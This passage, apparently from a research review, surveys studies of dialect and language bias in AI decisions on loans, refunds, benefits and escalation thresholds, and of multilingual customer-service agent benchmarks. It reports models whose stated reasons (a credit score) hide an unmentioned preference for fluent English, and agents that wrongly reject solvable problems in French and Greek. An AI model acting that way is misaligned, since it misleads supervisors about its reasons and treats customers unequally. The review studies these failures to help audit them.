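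*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) adapted the test for language models. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the writers were like. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. The adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with the dialect were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. When the prompt named African Americans directly, its top adjectives were all flattering, including intelligent and brilliant. The models also gave writers of the dialect less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death.

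In these hypothetical decisions, the models had almost no information besides a short text. For example, a model had to sentence a defendant based on that text alone, whereas a refund request comes with a purchase date and a policy. The experiment is good evidence that a dialect can trigger prejudice in these models, which are now several generations old, but it doesn't show how often that prejudice would change a decision when the model also has relevant facts.

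Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, criticize the tweet pairs. Online crowdworkers wrote the standard English versions. Their instructions described standard English as the language of formal settings and told them to spell out acronyms, correct punctuation and delete emoticons. The workers were supposed to keep swear words, apart from one racial slur, but often removed them. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained more swear words than its translation. A model could therefore rate the original writer as ruder because of the swearing, regardless of the dialect.

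Profanity is unlikely to explain the whole result. Hofmann and colleagues also compared tweets that were not translations of each other and got very similar results, although such tweets can differ in topic. They tested eight features of the dialect separately, including "finna" for the near future and "ain't" as a general negative, and found that each one evoked the stereotypes. But profanity may still account for some of the effect, so its size is uncertain. Companies that build matched cases could have a similar problem. If their translators tidy up complaints, they will be testing politeness and punctuation along with dialect.

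Harvey and colleagues would ideally collect the text from speakers of each dialect, but as a cheaper alternative they recommend Multi-VALUE. This program uses fixed rules to insert a dialect's grammatical features into standard English. The rules come from an atlas in which 84 linguists recorded 235 features across 51 varieties of English. An auditor can change the dialect without changing the formality, or add typing errors as a separate step, as the team did in an audit of Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. They advise against having a language model write the dialect, because models tend to exaggerate it.

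### Stated identity and side-by-side comparison

Two papers from 2026 extend the method, but neither fully solves the problem with the texts. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, avoided the disputed tweets. They asked two small open models to complete the same 2,219 sentence openings about politics, religion, race and gender, and changed only the request around them. In some versions the user stated an identity, such as a Black male sales executive. In others the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore. Stating a Black identity made the models refuse more often, while writing in dialect reduced refusals to nearly zero.

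A refusal in this experiment means declining to write a sentence, which is very different from refusing a refund. The dialect instructions are also synthetic, and they still differ in formality, since the African American one opens with "Yo" and the standard one is a neutral command. Even so, the experiment shows that naming a group in a prompt can push a model in the opposite direction from writing the prompt in that group's dialect. A company that tests for bias by adding an ethnicity to the customer's file has therefore not tested what happens when customers write in their own dialect.

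*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reuses 2,019 of the crowdworkers' tweet pairs, so Harvey's objection applies to its results too. Three models scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, either alone or next to its counterpart. The tweets in African American English got worse scores both ways. The gap was larger when the pair appeared together, although this increase was not consistent across other versions of Llama. Labelling the dialect by name widened the gap further.

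Nobody has repeated this comparison with decisions about money, but it matters for how a company sets up its agent. An agent that decides each refund as it arrives handles one customer at a time, but an agent that ranks a day's complaints to choose who gets a goodwill payment compares customers directly, so testing it on single complaints could understate its bias. Side-by-side tests have their own weakness, because repeating the same message with nothing else changed draws attention to the language. Critics of the original listening experiments had already raised this problem.

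### Real conversations before a benefits question

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real people's conversations with various chatbots rather than rewritten text. They took 8,011 conversations by 1,396 people from a public dataset that records each person's gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. They put each conversation before each test question, so the model answered as if the same person had just asked it. The questions about US government benefits included every fact needed to decide eligibility, in the same words for every user. Two open models, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion), answered yes or no.

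The study reports sensitivity and bias separately. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a model's answers differ significantly between a group and a reference group, in either direction. Bias is a consistent tendency across all the questions, such as telling women less often than men that they qualify. A model that favors women on 30 of 100 questions and favors men by the same amount on another 30 has a sensitivity of 60% and a bias of zero.

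In some subject areas, the models answered more than half the questions differently for Black and white users, or for women and men. Answers counted as different if the probability of a yes shifted detectably, even if no answer changed from no to yes. Each comparison used thousands of conversations, so even a tiny shift counted. About one question in twenty would also pass the test by chance, because the team did not correct for the number of questions.

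Bias in the benefits answers was more limited but consistent for gender. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users than men that they were eligible, although the eligibility rules did not depend on gender. The effects were small. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues plot gender and ethnicity gaps of roughly 0.1 or less in log odds, which is at most about 2.5 percentage points even when the model is evenly split between yes and no.

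It is hard to say what in the conversations caused these gaps, because the cases are not matched. People who write differently also talk about different things. Some conversations in the dataset were about values or controversial subjects, others were unguided, and some users may have stated their identity outright. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation but not for its exact topic. The vast majority of the Black participants were also from Africa, so the comparison by ethnicity is partly a comparison between regions. A company whose agent remembers earlier messages can still use the method, because a test that starts every case with a blank conversation leaves out history that may affect the decision.

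### Loan applications in casual or faulty English

A loan experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an actual decision. Seven models played a loan officer and approved or rejected invented applications from a set of 2,500. The team wanted to find influences that the models don't mention, without deciding in advance what to look for. A language model read a few applications and suggested features that might matter, such as gender or fluency. Another wrote each application in two versions, one with the feature and one without, and a third discarded features whose versions differed in other ways. The team then ran McNemar's test on the pairs of decisions, with a strict correction for the number of features tested.

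Google's two Gemma 3 models approved applications in flawless English more often than error-filled ones, by 3.5 percentage points in the smaller model (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.0) and 4.8 points in the larger (1.8 to 7.8). They also approved formal applications more often than casual ones, by 3.3 points in the smaller model and 4.4 in the larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved flawless applications 2.1 points more often than error-filled ones, but its approval rates for formal and casual applications did not differ significantly.

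The other four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, have no significant result for language or tone, but this is weak evidence that they ignore it. The search may never have proposed the feature for some of them, and with the usual number of applications the test could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 4 to 5 points. Reporting only the effects that pass such a strict test also tends to overstate their size. However, when the team ran the whole search five times on the smaller Gemma model, four of the runs found the preferences for good English and a formal tone.

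The models rarely gave language as a reason for their decisions. Among the pairs with different decisions, the smaller Gemma model cited English proficiency in 1.0%, and the larger one cited tone in 2.4%. In one pair, a dental hygienist earning $55,816 with a credit score of 584 asks for $3,064 to cover legal expenses. The model rejected the application full of mistakes because the credit score was too low, but approved the one in flawless English on the grounds that low debts and a stable job outweighed the same score. Either explanation would look like an ordinary credit judgement to a supervisor, so checking an agent's stated reasons is a poor way to find this kind of bias.

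Random variation between runs probably explains many of the individual changes in decision, but it doesn't explain the gaps. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and answered each version once, and 5% to 20% of pairs got different decisions, depending on the experiment. Random variation changes decisions in both directions, so it should not favour good English on average.

Changes in content are a bigger concern. In the published example of casual writing, an applicant wants $73,937 for a holiday. The formal version describes a much-needed break that will let the applicant's family recharge and create lasting memories. The casual version says the applicant wants to relax and have some great times, and doesn't mention the family. The model rejected the casual version because it treated the holiday as a sign of poor priorities. Some of the 4 points may therefore come from differences in what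 the applications claim, as with the rewritten bank complaints. The preferences also didn't appear consistently in the team's tests of hiring and university admissions, so they may not carry over to refunds.

### Poor English as a stated fact

In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) described each applicant's English to the models, whereas the models in the loan experiment had to notice the mistakes themselves. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played a US immigration officer and chose between two applicants 10,000 times. The researchers wrote each applicant's profile, which had nine attributes, in the same standard English. One line described the admission interview, in which the applicant spoke fluent English, spoke broken English, tried to speak English but couldn't, or used an interpreter.

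GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 penalised broken English much more heavily than people did. Mao and Zhao estimate how much each attribute adds to or subtracts from an applicant's appeal. Their estimates imply that if two applicants differed only in whether their English was fluent or broken, GPT-3.5 would pick the one with broken English about 9% of the time and GPT-4 about 13%. People who made the same kind of choices in an earlier experiment would do so about 42% of the time.

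The models responded more strongly than people to nearly every attribute, not only language, so their much larger penalty for broken English doesn't by itself show more prejudice about language. A fairer comparison measures that penalty against the advantage of already having a contract with an American employer over planning to look for work on arrival. Broken English cancels about half of that advantage for people, about two-fifths for GPT-4, and almost all of it for GPT-3.5. By this measure, GPT-4 puts no more weight on English than people do.

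The penalties are far larger than the 4 points in the loan experiment, but the two studies test different situations. Mao and Zhao's immigration officer has to choose one of two people, and the file lists their English as a relevant attribute. The loan officer reads a badly spelled application, with no suggestion that the applicant's English should count. A customer service agent could encounter both situations. If a colleague or another AI system has written "speaks little English" in the case notes, the agent is in the immigration officer's position. The company can delete such a note before a refund decision, but it would have to rewrite the customer's own message to remove the mistakes in it.

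### The same offer in four languages

Few experiments translate an entire request and compare the decisions. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small compensation decision. A user who has arrived for an appointment is offered part of the price back for waiting an hour, and an AI assistant accepts or declines on the user's behalf. The researchers varied the amount from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, asked five times at each step, and estimated the amount at which the assistant accepts half the time. They then repeated this with the prompt in French, Dutch and Chinese.

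| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

The effect on a user depends on the offer. At €20, all six models would usually accept in English, but Claude and Mixtral would usually decline in Dutch, Mixtral in French, and Mixtral and Llama in Chinese. The models nearly always demanded more money in the other languages than in English. The pattern doesn't fit an adjustment for the cost of living where each language is spoken, which Cedro and colleagues considered as an explanation.

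Some of these differences are no larger than those caused by rewording the English prompt. Gemini's price rose sixfold when the user asked for help in the first person, more than it rose in any other language. Mixtral's rose from €7.95 to €31.98 when the appointment was with a doctor and fell to €2.10 when it was with a lawyer. The effect of language is clearest for Llama, whose price stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in every English variation but rose sixfold in French and to more than €1,000 in Chinese.

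The assistant in this experiment works for the user, so a high price means it turns down money the user might have wanted. A company's agent deciding whether to pay compensation has the opposite role. The experiment also translated the whole prompt, including the assistant's instructions. In most companies, the instructions and policy would stay in English and only the customer's message would change, which could make the effect smaller or larger.

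### Dutch and English requests

*Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) comes closest to testing decisions about refunds and eligibility. Huijzer and Chen worked with the Dutch agency for employment and social security, and used 70 requests that included refunds, a product return, loans, an insurance claim, housing and welfare. Each request gave arguments on both sides and asked whether to approve it. They removed references specific to the United States, had Claude 3 translate the texts into Dutch, and had a reviewer check the translations. They varied the age, gender and background of the person concerned, and either stated gender and background or implied them through a name. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o then answered yes or no, in English or Dutch.

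The paper is mainly about differences between demographic groups, but its averages also show the effect of language:

| Model and how the person is described | Average chance of "yes" in English | Average chance of "yes" in Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, background stated | 52.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-3.5, background implied by name | 50.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o, background stated | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o, background implied by name | 83.3% | 81.0% |

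For GPT-3.5, switching from English to Dutch raised the chance of a yes by 26 to 29 percentage points. The largest gap between demographic groups in the same data was under 6 points. The newer GPT-4o was only about 2 points less favourable in Dutch than in English.

However, GPT-3.5 may have appeared more generous in Dutch only because it tends to say "ja" more readily than "yes", since "yes" was the favourable answer to nearly all the questions. Kearney and colleagues guarded against this in their benefits questions by making "yes" and "no" equally likely to be the favourable answer. An auditor can do the same by also asking whether the company should refuse the request.

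GPT-4o's small gap is a difference between averages, so it doesn't establish that the model decides each request the same way in both languages. Huijzer and Chen don't report how often the decision on the same request changed between languages. Most requests got a near-certain answer, and a single request that went from a certain yes to a certain no would lower the average by 1.4 points. The gap could therefore come from one or two requests that reversed completely, or from many that reversed in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

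The language can also change how much demographic characteristics affect decisions. In Huijzer and Chen's breakdown by subject, the gaps between demographic groups were on average 46% larger in Dutch than in English. By contrast, when Arcuschin and colleagues adapted an earlier study of GPT-3.5 in three languages, they found six significant biases in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian. A company that has checked its agent for gender or ethnic bias in English therefore needs to check again in the other languages it serves.

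A brief search found no newer experiment that gives current models translated requests for refunds or benefits and compares the decisions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, the closest recent substitute, tested models on Swiss ballot questions in four languages and found that consistency varied widely by model. Claude gave the same answer in all four languages on 93.8% of the questions, close to GPT-5.4, but Llama did so on only 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. Llama answered yes to 94% of the questions in Italian and 54% in French. Refund decisions may well be more consistent, because ballot questions come with no policy or purchase record to base an answer on, but a company can't infer from GPT-5.4's consistency that a cheaper model will be consistent too.

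## Escalation thresholds set in English and used in other languages

In the loan, benefit and compensation experiments, a model had to decide every case. A company can instead let the model decide only when it is confident and escalate everything else to a person. Escalation should catch many of the mistakes a model makes in a language it handles badly, but if the model's confidence doesn't fall along with its accuracy, the wrong decisions will go through without review.

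### From a probability to an action

Several companies now sell decision models for this job. The first was Jev, which gave a probability for each possible remedy in the reworded bank complaints. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes a rival built for routing, classification, prioritisation, verification and workflow control.

The company's software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. That probability is called the model's confidence. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the software acts on that option, and if not, it escalates the case. Coverage is the share of cases in which the confidence reaches the threshold.

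How well this works depends partly on calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, which Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, writes as

P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c

This describes groups of answers rather than single ones. Of 1,000 refund decisions made with a confidence of 0.9, about 900 should be right, but nobody can tell from that number which 900.

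A threshold set in English can let through more errors in another language, even if the model is perfectly calibrated in both. Suppose a company wants 95% of accepted answers to be right, and a threshold of 0.6 achieves this in English. Nine in ten accepted answers have a confidence of 0.99 and the rest have 0.6, so 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 95.1% are right. In Tamil, more requests are difficult for the model, and a quarter of the accepted answers have a confidence of 0.6. Accuracy is then 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 89.3%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would prevent most of these errors, but it would send a quarter of these Tamil cases to a person and only a tenth of the English ones. If the model is also overconfident in Tamil, even more of the accepted answers will be wrong.

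### A 95% threshold in thirteen other languages

In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this on 25 downloadable decision models, all from the top 27 of a public leaderboard. They used 25,626 test items, with the same questions in 14 languages, including English. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8. Every model lost accuracy in every language other than English, with average losses ranging from 1.6 points in Malay to 7.8 in Tamil. In English, the models were overconfident by only 0.4 points on average, so most of the overconfidence appeared when the language changed.

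For each model, the team then found the lowest threshold at which 95% of accepted English answers were right, and applied it unchanged to the other languages. Accuracy among accepted answers was 92.6% on average and 90.0% in Tamil. The table applies the averages to 10,000 cases in each language. Its last column uses a threshold chosen to restore 95% accuracy in Tamil.

| | English | Tamil, English threshold | Tamil, own threshold |
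|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,380 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrongly decided | 430 | 800 | 300 |
| Rightly decided | 8,190 | 7,200 | 5,700 |

If a company uses the English threshold for Tamil, 620 more customers wait for a person than in English, and 370 more get a wrong decision. The error rate among accepted answers is 10%, compared with 5% in English. A company that tracked only escalations would see more Tamil cases going to staff and might conclude that the safeguard was working.

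### The price of a separate threshold

To choose a threshold for Tamil, a company needs Tamil cases labelled with the correct decisions. Across the 13 languages, Du and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 93.7% with 50 labelled items per language, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500.

The extra reviews cost more than the labels. Coverage in Tamil falls from 80% to 60%, so 2,000 more customers in every 10,000 wait for a person. The agent would have decided 500 of these cases wrongly and 1,500 correctly. The company therefore pays for four extra reviews to avoid each error, assuming that its staff decide those cases correctly. That may be worthwhile for a large insurance claim but not for a $5 refund.

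The tradeoff is steep partly because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil than in English. If you pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher confidence 89.5% of the time in English and 85.3% of the time for the same questions in Tamil. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because it doesn't change how the cases are ranked.

Another repair, temperature scaling, adjusts the confidence itself. It divides the model's raw score z for each option by a constant T before converting the scores into probabilities:

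pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ / T)

A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The highest-scoring option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. With 500 labelled items per language, the method cut the average calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy among answers of similar confidence) from 4.1 to 2.9 points. A T chosen on English alone overcorrected in the other languages, turning 2.7 points of overconfidence into 2.1 points of underconfidence.

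Temperature scaling helps a company that wants to keep one threshold for all languages. If each language already has its own threshold, it adds nothing for yes-or-no decisions, because it leaves the cases in the same order of confidence. Brom found that it made very little difference to most of the threshold rules on questions with more options.

### Commercial models and longer waits

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models mostly escalate more outside English. It tested decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The models had to identify what the user wanted from 59 options, and needed a confidence of 0.9 to answer automatically. OpenAI's model correctly identified a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 0.98,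 0.52 and 0.30 respectively, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic answer.

Even among requests that a model interpreted correctly in both languages, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. OpenAI's model handled 59% of English requests automatically, but only 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. The error rate among accepted answers also rose in some languages, but never above 8.2%. When people wrote the requests in 16 African languages and translators put them into English, the English versions passed more often by 25 to 33 points, so translation from English does not fully explain the gap.

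Setting a separate threshold for each language did not make the waits equal. When every threshold was set for a 5% error rate, English coverage was 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages. The corresponding difference in Du and colleagues' data is 12 points.

A low calibration error can hide such problems. Brom tested Jev on requests from the same collection, with five options each, and found a calibration error of 3 points or less in every language. Yet a threshold set for 95% accuracy in English reliably kept that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants. In English, more than 99% of requests passed the threshold, and Jev chose the right option for 96.2% of them. That was only 1.2 points above the target, so the threshold failed wherever Jev's accuracy dropped by that much or more.

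Spelling errors can use up the same margin within one language. Brom added typing errors and similar noise to English and Portuguese requests. This lowered Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but thresholds chosen on clean text did not reliably meet their 95% target in 9 of 12 tests. A company that tests only neatly written messages can therefore set a threshold too low for customers who misspell words.

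*Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) reports another weakness that average calibration doesn't reveal. On sentiment and emotion tasks, Jev's calibration error was no higher in Indonesian regional languages than in Indonesian, but its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Escalating the least confident cases therefore removed fewer errors.

### Making the repairs reliable

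With 500 labels, accuracy averages 94.9%, but individual languages can fall below 95%. When Yao and colleagues chose thresholds on half of their requests and checked them on the other half, about half of the thresholds led to error rates above the 5% limit. This is expected when picking the lowest threshold that meets the target, because it leaves no margin for chance variation.

A safer method uses a threshold only if a statistical test on the labelled cases can rule out an error rate above 5%. At 90% confidence, even a threshold with no errors needs 45 accepted cases to pass, because a system with a 5% error rate would get 45 right in a row about 10% of the time (0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.099). With 300 labelled requests per language, the method found a threshold that passed in 63% of attempts for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's. Customers using other languages would also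 still wait for a person much more often than English speakers. With 500 labels, Perplexity's model handled 78% of English requests but an average of 46% in the other languages, counting attempts that found no threshold as 0%.

Translating each request into English first is a cheaper option. At the threshold of 0.9, it shrank the average gap on correctly understood requests to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. OpenAI's model then handled 58% of Swahili requests instead of 36%, but its error rate on those it handled rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. With thresholds set for equal error rates, English coverage was still 7 to 14 points higher.

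An agent can also escalate to another model instead of waiting for a person. Fadli and colleagues sent the 10–30% of cases where Jev was least confident to a small model trained on the local languages. The combination did at least as well as the better of the two models alone.

If the stronger system is better, customers whose cases are escalated least may lose out. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) sent the least confident half of a small model's answers in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu to a larger model. Escalation rates differed between languages by 3 to 30 points, and English had the lowest rate in five of nine tests. Escalating the same share of answers in every language would have raised English accuracy by 1.35 points on average and lowered accuracy in the others by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The models were very small and answered multiple-choice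 questions. On the hardest set, confidence was barely better than chance at identifying errors the larger model could correct.

### Choosing the base model

Developers usually build a decision model by training a general-purpose model, called the base model, further on decision tasks. In Du and colleagues' tests, the base model mattered far more in Tamil than a model's rank on the leaderboard, whose public tests are only in English. All eight models based on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. One developer's model based on Qwen3.8 lost 15.0 points, while its model based on Gemma 4 lost 3.0, although the Qwen model ranked higher on the leaderboard. The Gemma model ranked 17th but was the most accurate of all 25 across the 14 languages.

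The Tamil figures in the table of 10,000 cases are averages over both groups, so a company using a Qwen3.8 model should expect worse results than the table shows, and one using Gemma 4 should expect better. The choice of base model made little difference in German, Spanish and Malay.

Before any training on decisions, Qwen3.8 already lost 21.4 points in Tamil, compared with 3.9 for untuned Gemma 4. After the team trained it on English decisions, it still lost 19.6 points. Replacing 2,000 of the 24,000 training items with Tamil ones cut the loss to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 cut it to 11.9. A model built on a weak base can still do well, however. Untuned Qwen3.5 lost 16.3 points, but the two published models built on it lost only 4.6 on average, a result the team's own training could not match.

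### From test questions to service cases

Du and colleagues' questions cover school subjects, logic, sentiment, harmful content and other general tasks. None is a service case with a policy and a customer's records. Machine translation probably understates some of the losses, and their size depends heavily on the task. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points and confidence by 3.1 when models had to recognise what a user wants, the task closest to customer service. Both barely fell when models identified the topic of a text. When they judged whether one statement follows from another, accuracy fell by 9.8 points but confidence by only 4.0.

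Applying a refund policy to a customer's account of events is probably more like that last task than like sorting by topic. But many refund decisions depend on dates and amounts in the company's records, which are the same whatever language the customer uses.

A conversational agent may also have no numerical threshold and decide from its instructions when to give up. That decision can also vary by language. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), multilingual models prompted to watch for unsolvable maths problems recognised them about equally often in English, French and Greek, but wrongly rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. A service agent with the same tendency would escalate Greek-speaking customers' cases that it could have settled.

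The timing of a handover to staff affects the quality of service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that when staff took over because a request was beyond the agent's abilities, customer ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those of chats handled entirely by people. When staff took over only after software had detected frustration or scepticism, the chats were longer and the service was worse. The experiment didn't compare languages, but an agent that keeps misunderstanding a customer before it escalates could easily cause the same kind of late handover.

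## Simulated customer-service conversations by text and voice

In the threshold tests, each model received one complete request at a time. In a service conversation, the agent has to ask for missing facts, find the customer's records, apply a policy and then make a change, and a misunderstanding at any step can alter the outcome. Several benchmarks now run such conversations from start to finish in more than one language, with a language model playing the customer. Nearly all report task success, meaning whether the agent left the records in the state an answer key requires. Success rates are relevant to whether customers get equal decisions, but they show only how often an agent is right, not which customers it fails or how.

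### How τ-bench scores a conversation

Most of these benchmarks build on τ-bench, the artificial shop that Mei Davis's refund request came from. Yao and colleagues give the simulated customer an instruction, hidden from the agent, with a name, a goal, some preferences and sometimes a mood. Davis, for example, is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Besides this instruction, the customer sees only the conversation, while the agent also sees the policy and the results of its tool calls. They exchange messages until the customer sends a stop signal.

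Software then compares the shop's database with the answer key, a list of the changes a correct agent would have made. In Davis's case, the only correct change is the return of the water bottle. The key also requires the agent to tell Davis both possible savings, $54.04 and $41.64. A run scores 1 if the database and the messages both pass, and 0 otherwise. The rest of the wording doesn't affect the score, so the same key can be used to score a conversation in Tamil.

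This works only if each instruction allows a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the ones it rarely or never solved, but faults remained, especially in the airline tasks. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of test results, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Such faults tend to hide differences between languages, because if no agent can pass a task in English, the task can't show whether agents do worse in Tamil. People playing the customer on these tasks also behave differently from a simulated customer, so the success rates don't predict how an agent would do in live service.

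An agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. If it succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With three successes in four runs, pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5, because three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only successes. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but only about 25% in all of eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have managed eight successes in a row only about 2% of the time (0.61⁸). It must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely, much as repeat noise in the clinical study was concentrated in a minority of cases.

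Two of these figures are enough to work out how often an agent's success varies by chance. The formula for repeat noise, 2p(1 − p), also applies when p is the chance of success on a task, and averaging it over tasks gives

share of tasks with one success and one failure = 2 × (pass^1 − pass^2)

If an agent with a pass^1 of 0.60 and a pass^2 of 0.45 ran each task twice in the same language, it would succeed once and fail once on 30% of tasks. Its decisions could differ between runs even more often, since two failed runs can end in different decisions.

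### Translating the conversation, the tools and the records

Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, translated a later version of the benchmark into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. It has 278 tasks in a shop, an airline and a phone company. The agents were GPT-5-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-235B, and each attempted every task three times. To find out which part of the system is sensitive to language, the team compared four settings:

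| Setting | Conversation | Tool descriptions | Policy and records | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | English | 0.62 |
| Conversation only | Translated | English | English | 0.61 |
| Tools only | English | Translated | English | 0.55 |
| Everything | Translated | Translated | Translated | 0.51 |

Many companies keep their policy and records in English and let customers write in their own language. In that setting, success fell by only one percentage point on average. It fell by 11 points when the team translated everything, so a company that translates its whole system for Thai customers could serve them worse than if it had translated nothing.

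The figure for tools is hard to interpret because it covers only two agents, while the others cover three. In English, Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on 0.75 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini on 0.66 and Qwen3-235B on 0.45. Leaving out Kimi gives an English average of 0.555, in which case translating the tools would have barely lowered success. Leaving out Qwen gives 0.705, and the drop would be about 15 points.

The small loss in the conversation-only setting also calls for some caution. A judge model found critical errors, meaning errors that go against what the customer wants or can't be corrected, in 38.3% of GPT-5-mini's English conversations and 39.8% to 47.7% of those in the other languages. But the simulated customer also made more critical errors in the other languages (22.2% to 28.1%, compared with 21.0% in English), so the agent isn't responsible for the whole increase. In every setting, the agent's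 most common mistakes were leaving out a required action, breaking a policy rule and misreading the request. It rarely gave a tool badly formed inputs.

With everything translated, average success ranged from 0.58 in Mandarin to 0.45 in Thai. The shop, where the tasks are most like refund requests, was the hardest of the three businesses for every agent. Qwen3-235B's success there fell from 0.59 in English to 0.25, though some of that drop may come from faults in the translated shop rather than the agent.

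Nguyen and colleagues also divide pass^3 by pass^1 to get the chance that an agent that has succeeded once would succeed on two further runs. It was 0.66 in English and 0.62 with everything translated, so even English-speaking customers couldn't count on getting the same correct result again. Across the nine combinations of agent and business, success in English correlated strongly with success in the other languages (0.90 to 0.96). The correlation was weaker for reliability, especially between English and Thai (0.49).

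### A Japanese shop with Japanese customers

Translating a simulated shop's text can leave its customers with American names and addresses, so Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, gave them Japanese ones. They also replaced American airports with Japanese ones, converted dollars to yen and had experts review the text. They repaired about a tenth of the shop and airline tasks, because faults had survived earlier corrections. In three shop tasks, the answer key required the agent to refuse to exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy contained no such rule, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed.

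The cleanest comparison between the languages uses the 80 shop tasks that needed no repairs or other changes to fit Japan:

| Agent | Success in English | Success in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.5% | 85.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 85.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 72.1% | 35.4% |
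| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 52.5% | 5.0% |

Within the Qwen3.5 family, the loss in Japanese grows from 7 points in the largest model to 47.5 in the smallest. A company that switches to a smaller model to save money could make its service somewhat worse in English and much worse in Japanese. The strongest agents lost little or nothing in the shop, but one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a success rate 9.8 points lower in Japanese on the unchanged airline tasks.

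The simulated customer caused some of the failures in Japanese. Its guidelines were in Japanese, and it often ended the conversation before the agent had finished. When the team gave it the guidelines in English but still had it speak Japanese, GLM-5.2's successes in the shop rose from 279 to 305 out of 342 runs. That gain of almost 8 percentage points is larger than the model's measured loss in the table.

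One translated sentence in an agent's instructions can have an even larger effect. The original benchmark includes an instruction to produce JSON, a data format meant for software. Kimi-K3 mostly ignored this instruction in English, but in Japanese it often sent JSON to the customer instead of a normal reply. Removing the instruction raised its success rate on the phone-company tasks from 67.0% to 84.8%. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that Kimi-K3 was bad at Japanese.

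### Football tickets and shopping carts

No language is hard for every model, at least among languages with plenty of training text. In *Ticket-Bench*, Almeida, Laitz and colleagues (2025) gave agents 170 requests for football tickets in each of six languages: English, Spanish, French, Italian, German and Portuguese. The requests used local teams, cities and names. A typical customer asks for their team's cheapest match in a certain city and says nothing more, so the agent has to find and buy the ticket by itself.

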